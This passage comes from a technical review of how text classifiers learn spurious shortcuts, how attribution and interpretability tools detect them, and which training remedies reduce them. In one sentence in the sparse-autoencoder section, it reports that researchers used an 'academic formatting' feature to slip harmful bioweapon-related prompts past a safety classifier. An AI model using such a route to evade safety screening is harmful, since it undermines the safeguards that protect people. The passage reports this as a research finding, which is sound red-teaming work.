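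The tenth pattern, which required a word like "always" or "every" in the first sentence and one like "never" or "no" in the second, had the highest odds ratio, 10.0, but failed the test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a model will not necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data. Their conclusion is right, but this pattern is a poor example of it. The average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns that passed, and with only 27 edited examples, the test would probably have missed a real effect of that size.

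RoBERTa, trained on the same data and tested with the same edits, used only six of the patterns. BERT used three that RoBERTa did not. One of these combines a word like "is" or "there" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second, which raises the odds of a contradiction more than fivefold. Removing this combination clearly changed BERT's predictions but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's. Since the data and the edits were identical, no statistic computed from the data could have predicted the difference between the two models.

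The size of each effect is less certain than its existence. When several patterns occurred in one text, GPT-4o removed them together, so the fall in probability measures the whole edit and is an upper limit for any one pattern. In one example, the second sentence uses "neither", "nor" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal can have the pagoda form. The edited version says the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". This is still a negation, but the program recorded it as removed because "cannot" was not on its list of negation words. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from the inference task and a collection of online comments, and found that the original label was still correct in 94.

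Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the ones people prefer, and the benchmark pairs preferred answers with rejected ones. In one part, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with preferred answers (odds ratio 22.7). In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

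The researchers say these results recover known biases of reward models, but they did not test any reward model for these biases, so they have found only correlations in the data. Some of the correlations may be legitimate. The strongest, with an odds ratio of 161, was between preferred answers and refusal phrases in reply to requests for personal information, which a model is often right to refuse.

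### No shortcuts found in sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the full procedure to BERT classifiers for two collections of film reviews, IMDB and the shorter Stanford sentences (SST-2). Ten patterns passed the statistical filter in each collection, but only eight on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples to test. By the researchers' criteria, BERT used none of the tested patterns. Removing a pattern lowered the probability of its label by an average of 0.67 percentage points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

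The patterns were almost all lists of opinion words, such as "bad", "worst" and "terrible" or "great", "excellent" and "admirable". Ravuru and Srivastava expected to find nothing, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. But they also describe these as correlations that models "have learned to ignore", which does not follow. An edit that removes "worst" but keeps the review hostile must express the hostility in other words. If BERT's prediction stays the same, BERT has detected the hostility in the new wording, but it may still have used "worst" in the original.

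The test is also less sensitive on long reviews. Suppose a review contains four opinion words and each multiplies the odds of a positive label by five. The odds are then 625 to 1, a probability of 0.998. Deleting one word lowers the odds to 125 to 1, a probability of 0.992. That drop of 0.6 points is about the average for IMDB and far below the 3-point threshold, even though the classifier used the deleted word as much as any of the others.

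Two other results by Ravuru and Srivastava fit this reading. When they erased the patterns from BERT's internal representation of IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 92.1 to 72.2 per cent. They attribute the loss to erasing sentiment as a whole along with the words, but BERT was almost certainly using what the words convey. On the collection of online comments, where the task is to detect abuse, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. Removing them lowered the probability BERT assigned to abuse by 66.8 points. Insults are as relevant to abuse as "worst" is to a bad review, so a pattern can have a large effect in this test and still be relevant to the task. The test measures whether a model depends on a pattern, but a person has to judge whether it should.

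None of the twenty sentiment patterns included a film title, a person's name, a genre or a numerical score, so the result does not rule out that BERT uses any of these. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already shown that BERT, trained on IMDB reviews, often predicts the sentiment implied by a score such as "7/10" even when the words around it imply the opposite. For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava also tested only one model from a single training run, and the reviewer who checked the edits saw none from film reviews.

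A rare title would probably not have reached the test. GPT-4o received only 40 examples at a time, with instructions to find patterns that appeared in at least a few of them. A title that occurs in 0.3 per cent of reviews would turn up, on average, once in every eight batches. But in the experiment by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, actors' names that appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews misled GPT-2.

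## Can explanation tools find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

An edit test can only check for a shortcut that has already been proposed. UNMASK used a language model to propose shortcuts, and it would probably have missed a rare film title. Attribution methods instead score how much each token contributed to a prediction, so in principle they can reveal a word that nobody had suspected.

### How LIME scores words

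Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, the deletion method that DeYoung and colleagues later applied to film reviews, as a way to explain any classifier's predictions without looking inside it. LIME makes many copies of a text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's probability for every copy. It then searches for word weights that reproduce those probabilities. For a copy z, the simple model predicts

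g(z) = constant + sum of the weights of the words still present in z

and LIME chooses the weights that minimise

sum over all copies of closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's own probability. Closeness shrinks as a copy loses more words, so the weights mainly describe how the classifier behaves near the original text. LIME also limits how many words may have a weight, usually to ten or fewer, because nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds of entries.

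Ignoring "was", the review "Titanic was wonderful" has only four possible copies. The naive Bayes classifier gives a probability of a positive label of 0.978 for the complete review, 0.900 with only the title, 0.833 with only "wonderful", and 0.5 with neither. If all four copies count equally, the best fit has a constant of 0.56, a weight of 0.27 for "Titanic" and a weight of 0.21 for "wonderful". LIME therefore ranks the title first, as it should. The fit is only approximate because naive Bayes multiplies odds, while LIME adds weights. For the complete review, the constant and the two weights add up to 1.04, which is too high for a probability.

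Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers for book and DVD reviews that they had trained to use at most ten words from any one review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the classifiers used.

### Message headers and snow

The best-known demonstration of LIME concerns a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier labelled 94 per cent of held-out messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

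Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages about each subject and compared this classifier with one trained after someone had removed many of the unhelpful words by hand.

| Accuracy on | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out newsgroup messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| New web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher held-out accuracy, but people recruited online, who had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better one from explanations of six messages. In another experiment, similar participants marked words that the classifier should not use. Three rounds of this took about eleven minutes, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

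None of these people had to know about the header problem beforehand, but it was easy to spot because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with God. A word like "performances" in a film review would have been harder to spot.

The other demonstration used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they showed the students the same pictures with explanations that highlighted the snow.

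| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had already thought of the snow before they saw the explanations, and the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. It also didn't include a reliable classifier, so trust might have fallen partly because explanations make people more suspicious of any classifier.

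### Planted tokens in film reviews

Nobody knows every word a real classifier uses, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is correct. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by adding known shortcuts to the training data. They invented tokens that occur in no real text and inserted them at random places in copies of film reviews and online comments. Adding these copies made each training set 20 per cent larger. In the simplest version, a single token determined the copy's label. In a harder version, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present, and in a third version the order of two tokens determined the label.

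The researchers also verified that the models had learned the rule. On test texts whose label depended only on the planted tokens, every model trained on data containing those tokens scored at least 99.7 per cent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

Besides LIME, Bastings and colleagues tested methods based on gradients. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how steeply the output would rise or fall if each number changed slightly. These slopes must be combined into one score per token. One method treats the slopes as a vector and takes its length. Another averages them, so rises and falls cancel out. Slopes of 3 and −3 have a length of 4.2 but an average of zero. A third method multiplies each slope by its corresponding number. Integrated Gradients is similar but averages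 the slopes over a series of steps from a blank text to the real one.

The table shows the share of planted tokens in IMDB reviews that each method ranked first (for a single token) or in the top two (for a pair).

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | Bi-LSTM, single token | Bi-LSTM, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
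| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, from masked or unknown words | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The length of the gradient worked best for finding shortcuts in BERT, but it found only half of the two-token shortcut in the Bi-LSTM. Seemingly minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Using the gradient's average instead of its length made it nearly useless, and Bastings and colleagues criticise Pezeshkpour and colleagues for using the average. Gradient times input on the Bi-LSTM shows that a method can score perfectly on single-token shortcuts and still fail on others.

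These were easy shortcuts because the planted rule was always right, whereas "Titanic" predicted praise only 90 per cent of the time. With real names, the methods can contradict each other. For one film-review sentence, the length of BERT's gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest. Someone who wondered whether the classifier relied on Clint Eastwood's name could have found support for either answer. The planted-token results favour the gradient's length for BERT, but they can't show what the model did with this name.

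### People who were not told what to look for

An explanation method may rank a shortcut first, yet people may not notice that it is a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, not on text. They planted one of three signals in the training images of one class: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images pushed more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as sound if each signal moved fewer than 10 per cent.

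When the tag was in the image, the attribution methods highlighted it whether or not the model used it. For dog photographs with a tag, the next table shows how similar each explanation is to an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means identical, and two random images score close to 0.

| Attribution method | Model that uses the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
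| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Anyone who saw the tag highlighted would have suspected the sound model almost as readily as the flawed one. The blur was even harder to detect, and the methods didn't reliably indicate it even when the researchers knew it was there. Text has similar features, such as a review's length or general style, which no highlighted word can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in LIME, which works on patches of an image and so couldn't explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro".

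Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations of sound and flawed models on images without the spurious signal, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. They conclude that these explanations give no warning. Their results on hand X-rays support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the two models' explanations had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper classes as weak, so the explanations did differ. But an engineer usually has no sound model to compare with, and an image without a tag cannot show that the tag is the problem.

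They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants, but not others, that the model might rely on spurious signals. The explanations included SmoothGrad, a list of influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

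| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations moved people from favouring the flawed model to being undecided. Only the group that had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has supplied, so its success is little evidence that explanation tools can find shortcuts nobody suspected.

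*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same problem with a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about whether some of them work for unknown signals. For text, the experiments of Bastings and colleagues with planted tokens also give some reason for hope, although no person had to spot the tokens.

### Tracing a prediction to its training reviews

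A highlighted "spielberg" doesn't explain why the model treats the name as praise. The reason lies in the training data, and influence functions are a way of looking for it there. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model each time:

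influence = (gradient for the prediction) · H⁻¹ · (gradient for the training example)

Each of the two gradients describes how the model's internal weights would have to change to fit one text better, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights. A high positive influence means that the training example supports the prediction.

The theory assumes a simpler kind of model than BERT, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested whether the estimates still held. They trained BERT on 10,000 film-review sentences, removed the 10 per cent with the most positive influence on a given prediction, and retrained. The model's confidence in that prediction fell by 6.0 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent when they removed a random 10 per cent. The estimates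 were therefore informative, though they took about ten minutes to compute for each prediction.

For sentiment, the influential training sentences tended to contain the same words that a gradient method had highlighted, so the two approaches mostly agreed. They didn't for natural language inference, where the training examples revealed more. When BERT judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager", the most influential training pairs were not about managers, but the two sentences in each pair shared most of their words. Highlighting words could hardly have exposed that pattern. Han and colleagues caution that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary for concluding that the model used it, but not sufficient. They also already knew about word overlap from McCoy and colleagues when they examined the examples.

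Reading whole training reviews to find what they have in common is laborious, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two approaches to highlight the words that made each training review influential. They tested this on the 100 IMDB reviews that contained a score such as "7/10", counting how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five tokens. It did so in 64 per cent of the reviews with Gradients alone, 78 per cent with Integrated Gradients, and 48 to 99 per cent with the combined methods, depending on the components. The researchers chose all 100 reviews because they contained a score, so the experiment shows that the methods can recover a known shortcut.

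The same researchers did find shortcuts that they believed nobody had reported. In a model that detects offensive tweets, the combined method flagged "!", "you" and "is", among other tokens. They confirmed these by hiding each token in the tweets that contained it. Hiding "you" changed 13.6 per cent of the predictions and hiding "!" changed 7.6 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random token. The method also flagged "white" and "trash", which together form an insult, so some of the flagged tokens were relevant to the task.

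Nine graduate students then looked for adjectives, first names or pronouns that had been planted as shortcuts in film reviews. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could type in new texts to see how the model reacted. They identified 3.7 per cent of the planted words with influential reviews alone, 31.6 per cent with Integrated Gradients, and 47.0 per cent with the two combined. Students with only the influential reviews mostly gave up early.

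This is the closest thing to a test of unsuspected shortcuts in sentiment, and even with the best tool the students missed more than half. They also knew that a shortcut existed and that it consisted of particular words, and the test reviews included many on which the shortcut failed. An engineer may not have these advantages. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it depends on a good set of test examples.

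### When "spielberg" moves next to "exquisite"

Chew and colleagues looked for shortcuts without explaining individual predictions. RoBERTa represents words as lists of numbers, and before it learns to classify reviews, words used in similar ways have similar lists. Training on sentiment changes these lists. The words with the lists most similar to that of "spielberg" were originally words such as "spiegel", "goldberg" and "iceberg", which mostly just look similar. After training on film-review sentences, they included "exquisite", "remarkable" and "lasting", so the model had come to represent the name much as it represents praise.

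To measure such movement, the researchers take a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training and ask a sentiment classifier f about each one:

spurious score = (1/100) × sum of |f(neighbour i before) − f(neighbour i after)|

"Wonderful" should score low, because its neighbours are presumably words of praise from the start. This is an advantage over the z-test, which flags both "wonderful" and "Titanic". In a trial with planted correlations, Chew and colleagues filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. "Movie" then scored 67.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.09 after training on an unfiltered sample. "Film", which they did not filter, scored 0.03.

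On real data the score was much less reliable. Human annotators judged the highest-scoring words, and the table gives the share they considered spurious.

| Training data | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An earlier method that needs several datasets reached 0.40, 0.35 and 0.32 on the film reviews. About half of the new method's suggestions were useful, which is good enough for a list that a person will check. Some of the accepted words are debatable, such as "not", "problem" and "taste" for film reviews. Joshi and colleagues would say that a classifier needs "not". Chew and colleagues took "Spielberg" from earlier work, and it isn't among the eight examples they list, so here too the method explained a shortcut that researchers already suspected.

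Losing a word's original meaning isn't always a fault either. "Typo" is a complaint in an e-book review, and a model that learned this would also move the word towards criticism. The analysis also feeds the model each word on its own, so it doesn't show how much the word matters in a full review.

### Features inside the model

More recent tools examine a model's internal activity. Eshuijs and colleagues traced how the actors' names they had planted affected GPT-2's predicted label. Early layers added information to the name's representation. In later layers, attention heads, which pass information between tokens, used it to shift the prediction. An attribution method built on those heads separated the planted names from other words better than the alternatives they tested. The method also showed that the model began to form a prediction before it had processed the whole review.

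Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that relates such features to a classifier's predictions and errors. In a news classifier, for example, one feature responds to sports statistics. The user can read passages that activate it, see which mistakes the classifier makes on them, and type in new text to see whether the feature responds.

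A feature can reveal a shortcut that no single word would. *AudioSAE* (2026) recounts an experiment by Bricken and colleagues with a classifier that screened prompts for links to biological weapons. One feature, which responded to academic formatting, counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The experimenters then used this feature to get harmful prompts past the classifier. But *AudioSAE* also cites a 2025 finding that such features had no advantage over ordinary linear classifiers in several tasks.

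Much of the systematic testing measures whether tools can remove a known shortcut, rather than whether they can find an unknown one. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers train a classifier on data with a known spurious correlation. They then train a second classifier to recognise the spurious signal, find the features it depends on most, and set those features to zero. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the same benchmark and gives the example of a classifier that should predict a person's profession but has learned to rely on gender. A good result means that the features separate gender from profession cleanly enough to delete one and keep the other. However, someone must first identify gender as the problem and supply labelled examples of it.

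### From a highlighted word to a shortcut

LIME's weights alone can show that a classifier depends on a word, because deleting words is a kind of edit. If "Titanic" has a large weight and the fitted model closely matches the classifier, the classifier's output on that review depends on the title being there. But deletion can understate a model's reliance on a word, as it did for the scores in IMDB reviews. Because LIME only deletes words, it would miss much of what swapping them reveals.

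Gradients, influential training reviews and shifted neighbours can produce candidate shortcuts without any change to the review. Each candidate then needs to be tested by editing the review before anyone calls it a shortcut, as the false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' dog photographs show. In the most convincing discoveries, researchers found a candidate first and then tested it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues hid the exclamation marks they had found, and Bricken and colleagues tried to fool their classifier.

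An explanation that highlights nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that does, because LIME can't give a weight to a word that isn't in the review. If one review in ten mentions *Titanic*, someone who reads explanations for ten random reviews has a 35 per cent chance of never seeing the title. For a name that occurs in 0.3 per cent of reviews, as some of the planted actors' names did, the chance of missing it in 100 explanations is 74 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure that selects texts whose explanations together cover the most important words. It would quickly bring up "Posting", but it measures a word's importance by adding its weights across all the texts, so a rare name would rank near the bottom.

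## Does training a model on the right reasons make it more reliable?

An engineer who discovers that a classifier relies on "Titanic" can delete the word from every review, but Wang and Culotta's deletions reduced performance on the majority group, and a classifier without access to the title cannot interpret "as good as Titanic". Other remedies keep the word and change how the model learns from it. Most of them require someone to know something in advance about the shortcut or the right reasons.

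| Remedy | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Penalise reliance on irrelevant words | Marks on the irrelevant words |
| Reward reliance on rationales | Marks on the relevant words |
| Add edited texts | Rewritten texts with the opposite label |
| Train for the worst group | The group of every training example |
| Retrain only the last layer | The groups of a smaller, balanced set of examples |

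### A penalty on irrelevant words

Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which normally measures only how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Ross and colleagues added a penalty for sensitivity to anything a person had marked as irrelevant:

loss = right answers + λ1 × right reasons + λ2 × size of the weights

right answers = −Σ over examples n and labels k of y_nk · log ŷ_nk

right reasons = Σ over examples n and inputs d of (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

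size of the weights = Σ_i θ_i²

The "right answers" term is the ordinary error, where y_nk is 1 if example n has label k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that label. In the "right reasons" term, A_nd is 1 if someone has marked input d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The derivative measures how the model's output changes with that input, so the term grows when the output is sensitive to a marked input. The sum of squared weights θ is a common guard against overfitting. λ1 and λ2 set the strength of each penalty.

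If a classifier adds up word weights, the slope for a word is its weight times (1 − 2p), where p is the probability of a positive label. In the made-up film reviews, "Titanic" has a weight of 2.20 (the logarithm of 9) and "Titanic was wonderful" has a p of 0.978. The slope is therefore −2.10, and the penalty is its square, 4.4. For "Titanic was dull", where the classifier is less certain, the penalty is only 0.4. Both reviews use the same weight for "Titanic", so training lowers it for both, while the weight of "wonderful", which nobody marked, can rise to compensate. The contrast constraint of 2007 lowered the title's weight only indirectly, by requiring the words inside the rationale to contribute more to the prediction.

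Ross and colleagues tried the penalty on the handwritten digits with misleading grey patches, where their network had scored 55 per cent on the test images. When they marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same level as a network trained and tested on images without patches. In a simpler set of artificial images, marking about 5 per cent of the examples was enough to change the rule the network learned. Fifty marked examples, or 0.2 per cent, were enough if every batch of training images included some of them.

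These experiments show that the penalty works when someone knows exactly where the irrelevant input is. The researchers did not test it on text with marked words. They also note that inputs are hard to mark when they have no individual meaning, such as the numbers in the lists that represent words in a neural network.

### Rewarding the use of rationales

Saying which words justify a label is often easier than listing everything that doesn't. Later researchers therefore trained neural networks to agree with human rationales, but the results were disappointing.

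In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) used two BERT networks, one to select tokens and the other to predict the label from those tokens. They tested this setup on reading comprehension, fact-checking and natural language inference. When they trained the selector to match human rationales, accuracy was lower than ordinary BERT's on two of the three tasks.

| Training | Reading comprehension | Fact-checking | Inference |
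|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Labels and human rationales | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best variant with rationales | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

The best variants penalized the selector more for omitting a marked token than for adding an unmarked one, let the predictor see the unselected words too, or did both. They were the best of 72 versions for the first two tasks and of 36 for inference, where the gain was not statistically significant. The results were uneven partly because rationales differ in quality. On reading comprehension, an ordinary BERT model answered 26 per cent of the examples wrongly when given only the human rationale, but it got about a quarter of those right when given the full text. Carton and colleagues had no sentiment data, and they expect rationales to behave differently in sentiment classification because reviewers often repeat an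 opinion throughout the text.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a relative of RoBERTa to classify sentiment in the Stanford film-review sentences and penalised it when its attention weights differed from human rationales. They either balanced this penalty against the ordinary classification error or forced the disagreement to be nearly as low as possible. The table gives macro F1, averaged over 15 training runs.

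| Training | Stanford sentences | ERASER film reviews | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon film and TV reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 83.9 |
| Rationales, attention in the last layer, balanced | 94.3 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 84.1 |
| Rationales, attention across all layers, forced | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 | 81.4 |

The balanced penalty produced small gains on the four new kinds of review, mostly because fewer training runs turned out badly. It also made attention in the last layer match the rationales much better, raising the AUC from 35.6 to 78.6. But when the researchers used a different attribution method, which follows each token's contribution through the whole network, agreement hardly changed (57.5 before, 57.8 after). The penalty had therefore changed last-layer attention without making the model rely much more on the rationales. This is possible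 because earlier layers have already passed information between tokens, so last-layer attention to "wonderful" can also bring in information about "Titanic" that the network has stored at that token.

The forced version closed this loophole. Agreement measured by the independent method rose to 81.3, so the model did rely more on the marked words, but it did worse on all five datasets. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that relying on human reasons makes a sentiment classifier more reliable. However, the penalty in this version pushed the model to attend equally to every marked token, which is stricter than relying on the rationale as a whole, and the researchers had derived the Stanford rationales by rule from people's ratings of phrases. A better way of using rationales might avoid this drop in performance.

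Results also vary with the model and the task. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) guided the last-layer attention of four small language models on 14 tasks, including film-review sentiment. The average score improved in 27 of the 56 model-task combinations. Most notably, BERT's F1 for recognising arguments rose by 14 per cent on unfamiliar topics, compared with 1 per cent on familiar ones. ModernBERT, a newer model, showed no consistent gain on either.

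### The dispute over edited texts

Training on Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's edited film reviews improved classifiers' performance on unedited Amazon reviews and tweets. The same procedure was less successful for natural language inference.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets of inference examples: 1,700 originals, those originals plus 6,600 edited versions of them, and 8,300 ordinary examples. On sentence pairs from other kinds of text, adding the edited versions gave better results than using the originals alone, but no better than using 8,300 ordinary examples. If editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, paying for new examples is therefore just as useful.

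The edited data contained less variety than the ordinary data, with 42,500 different four-word sequences against 60,200. The model trained with edits did worse than even the one trained on the originals alone on a test that added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, so the edits had probably strengthened the association between negation and contradiction.

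Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can do harm. Words that the workers leave unchanged become equally common under both labels. This removes the correlation between a shortcut such as "horror" and the label, but it does the same to any good evidence the workers happen not to change.

Suppose the workers reverse every opinion in the made-up film reviews by adding or removing "not" and keep all the other words. With the edited reviews included, "Titanic" occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and "wonderful" in 120 of each. Naive Bayes therefore gives no weight to the title, but it gives none to "wonderful" either. The only word it can still use is "not", even when a review doesn't contain it.

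Joshi and He tested this by sorting the edits in the inference data by type. They trained RoBERTa on either 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type, or 1,400 ordinary examples.

| Training examples | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on word replacements | Accuracy on negation edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| With insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| With word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

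Training on each kind of edit helped on new edits of the same kind and hurt on the other kinds shown here. But in a question-answering collection, training on word replacements helped with every type of edit tested. Training on a larger variety of edits improved accuracy on other kinds of text, even with the same number of examples.

BERT's accuracy on inference examples from new sources was 60.2 per cent after training on all the edit types together, compared with 59.7 per cent after training on ordinary data. RoBERTa's fell from 73.8 per cent with ordinary data to 70.0 per cent with the edits. Joshi and He suggest that a model with better prior training can learn from ordinary examples what it would have learned from the edits. Kaushik and colleagues' results fit this, since BERT gained less from edited reviews than their Bi-LSTM did.

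None of this refutes the gains on sentiment, which Kaushik and colleagues also measured against an equal number of ordinary reviews. Words of praise and complaint probably carry over from films to other products more easily than the edits in inference data do to new sentences. But even for sentiment, other kinds of edits may work better than minimal human ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that freer, machine-written rewrites of film reviews led to higher accuracy than the human edits on most new kinds of text. The human edits remained better for classifying other human-edited reviews, perhaps because the two sets resemble each other. *CoBA* (2025) uses a language model to break texts into short statements of fact and rebuild them, aiming to counter several spurious correlations at once.

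### Training for the worst group

Instead of marking words or rewriting texts, one can sort the training examples into groups and train for the group with the largest error. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study this method, known as group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation):

minimise, over the model's weights, the largest average loss in any group

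Suppose that 90 favourable and 10 hostile reviews mention *Titanic* but contain no other useful word, so the classifier must give them all the same probability p of being positive. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is lowest at p = 0.9. The loss is then 0.11 on each favourable review and 2.30 on each hostile one. Group DRO instead minimises the larger of the two losses, which is lowest at p = 0.5, where both are 0.69 and the title no longer shifts the prediction either way. In reviews that contain an opinion, the classifier can lower the loss in both groups only by using that opinion.

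A large neural network may memorise the ten hostile reviews and bring the training loss close to zero in both groups, while still relying on the title for new reviews. Sagawa and Hashimoto found that group DRO fails in this case, and that it needs early stopping or a stronger penalty on large weights. With these, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on an inference task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

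### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a remedy that takes less computation. The last layer of a classifier works much like logistic regression, but it weighs features computed by the network rather than words. One feature might respond to *Titanic* and another to praise. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the rest of the network unchanged and fits new weights for these features on data with groups of equal size.

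If the last layer is retrained on ten favourable and ten hostile reviews of *Titanic*, for example, the title feature loses its weight because it doesn't predict sentiment in those reviews, while the praise feature keeps its weight. The network still detects the title, but the last layer no longer uses it. This can work only if the network has already learned to detect praise, and twenty reviews would be very few for estimating the weights.

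DFR normally needs people to label the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava replaced those labels with the patterns that UNMASK had confirmed. For online comments, this matched the 70.1 per cent worst-group accuracy of DFR with hand-labelled groups. For natural language inference, it raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. UNMASK had confirmed no shortcuts in film reviews, so this method would have had no groups to use.

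Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared these remedies on text with a method of their own, InterpoLL, which needs no group labels. A small, weak model first tries to classify the training examples. Those it gets right count as the majority and those it gets wrong as the minority, on the assumption that a weak model depends heavily on shortcuts. The main model then mixes the internal representation of each majority example with that of a minority example that has the same label:

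mixed representation = (1 − λ) × majority example + λ × minority example

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. A favourable review of *Titanic* might thus be mixed with a favourable review of a film most critics disliked. Both contain praise, but only one contains the helpful title, so the mixture weakens the title's signal more than the praise. The weak model's mistakes may also include reviews that are simply difficult or wrongly labelled.

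The next table gives BERT's accuracy. The Amazon column gives the 10th percentile, which measures performance near the bottom of the range rather than on average.

| Training | Abusive tweets, average | Abusive tweets, minority | Online comments, average | Online comments, minority | Amazon reviews, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 35.6% | 85.2% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| Group DRO | 76.2% | 57.3% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 53.3% |
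| DFR | 76.3% | 56.9% | 83.7% | 69.8% | 53.4% |
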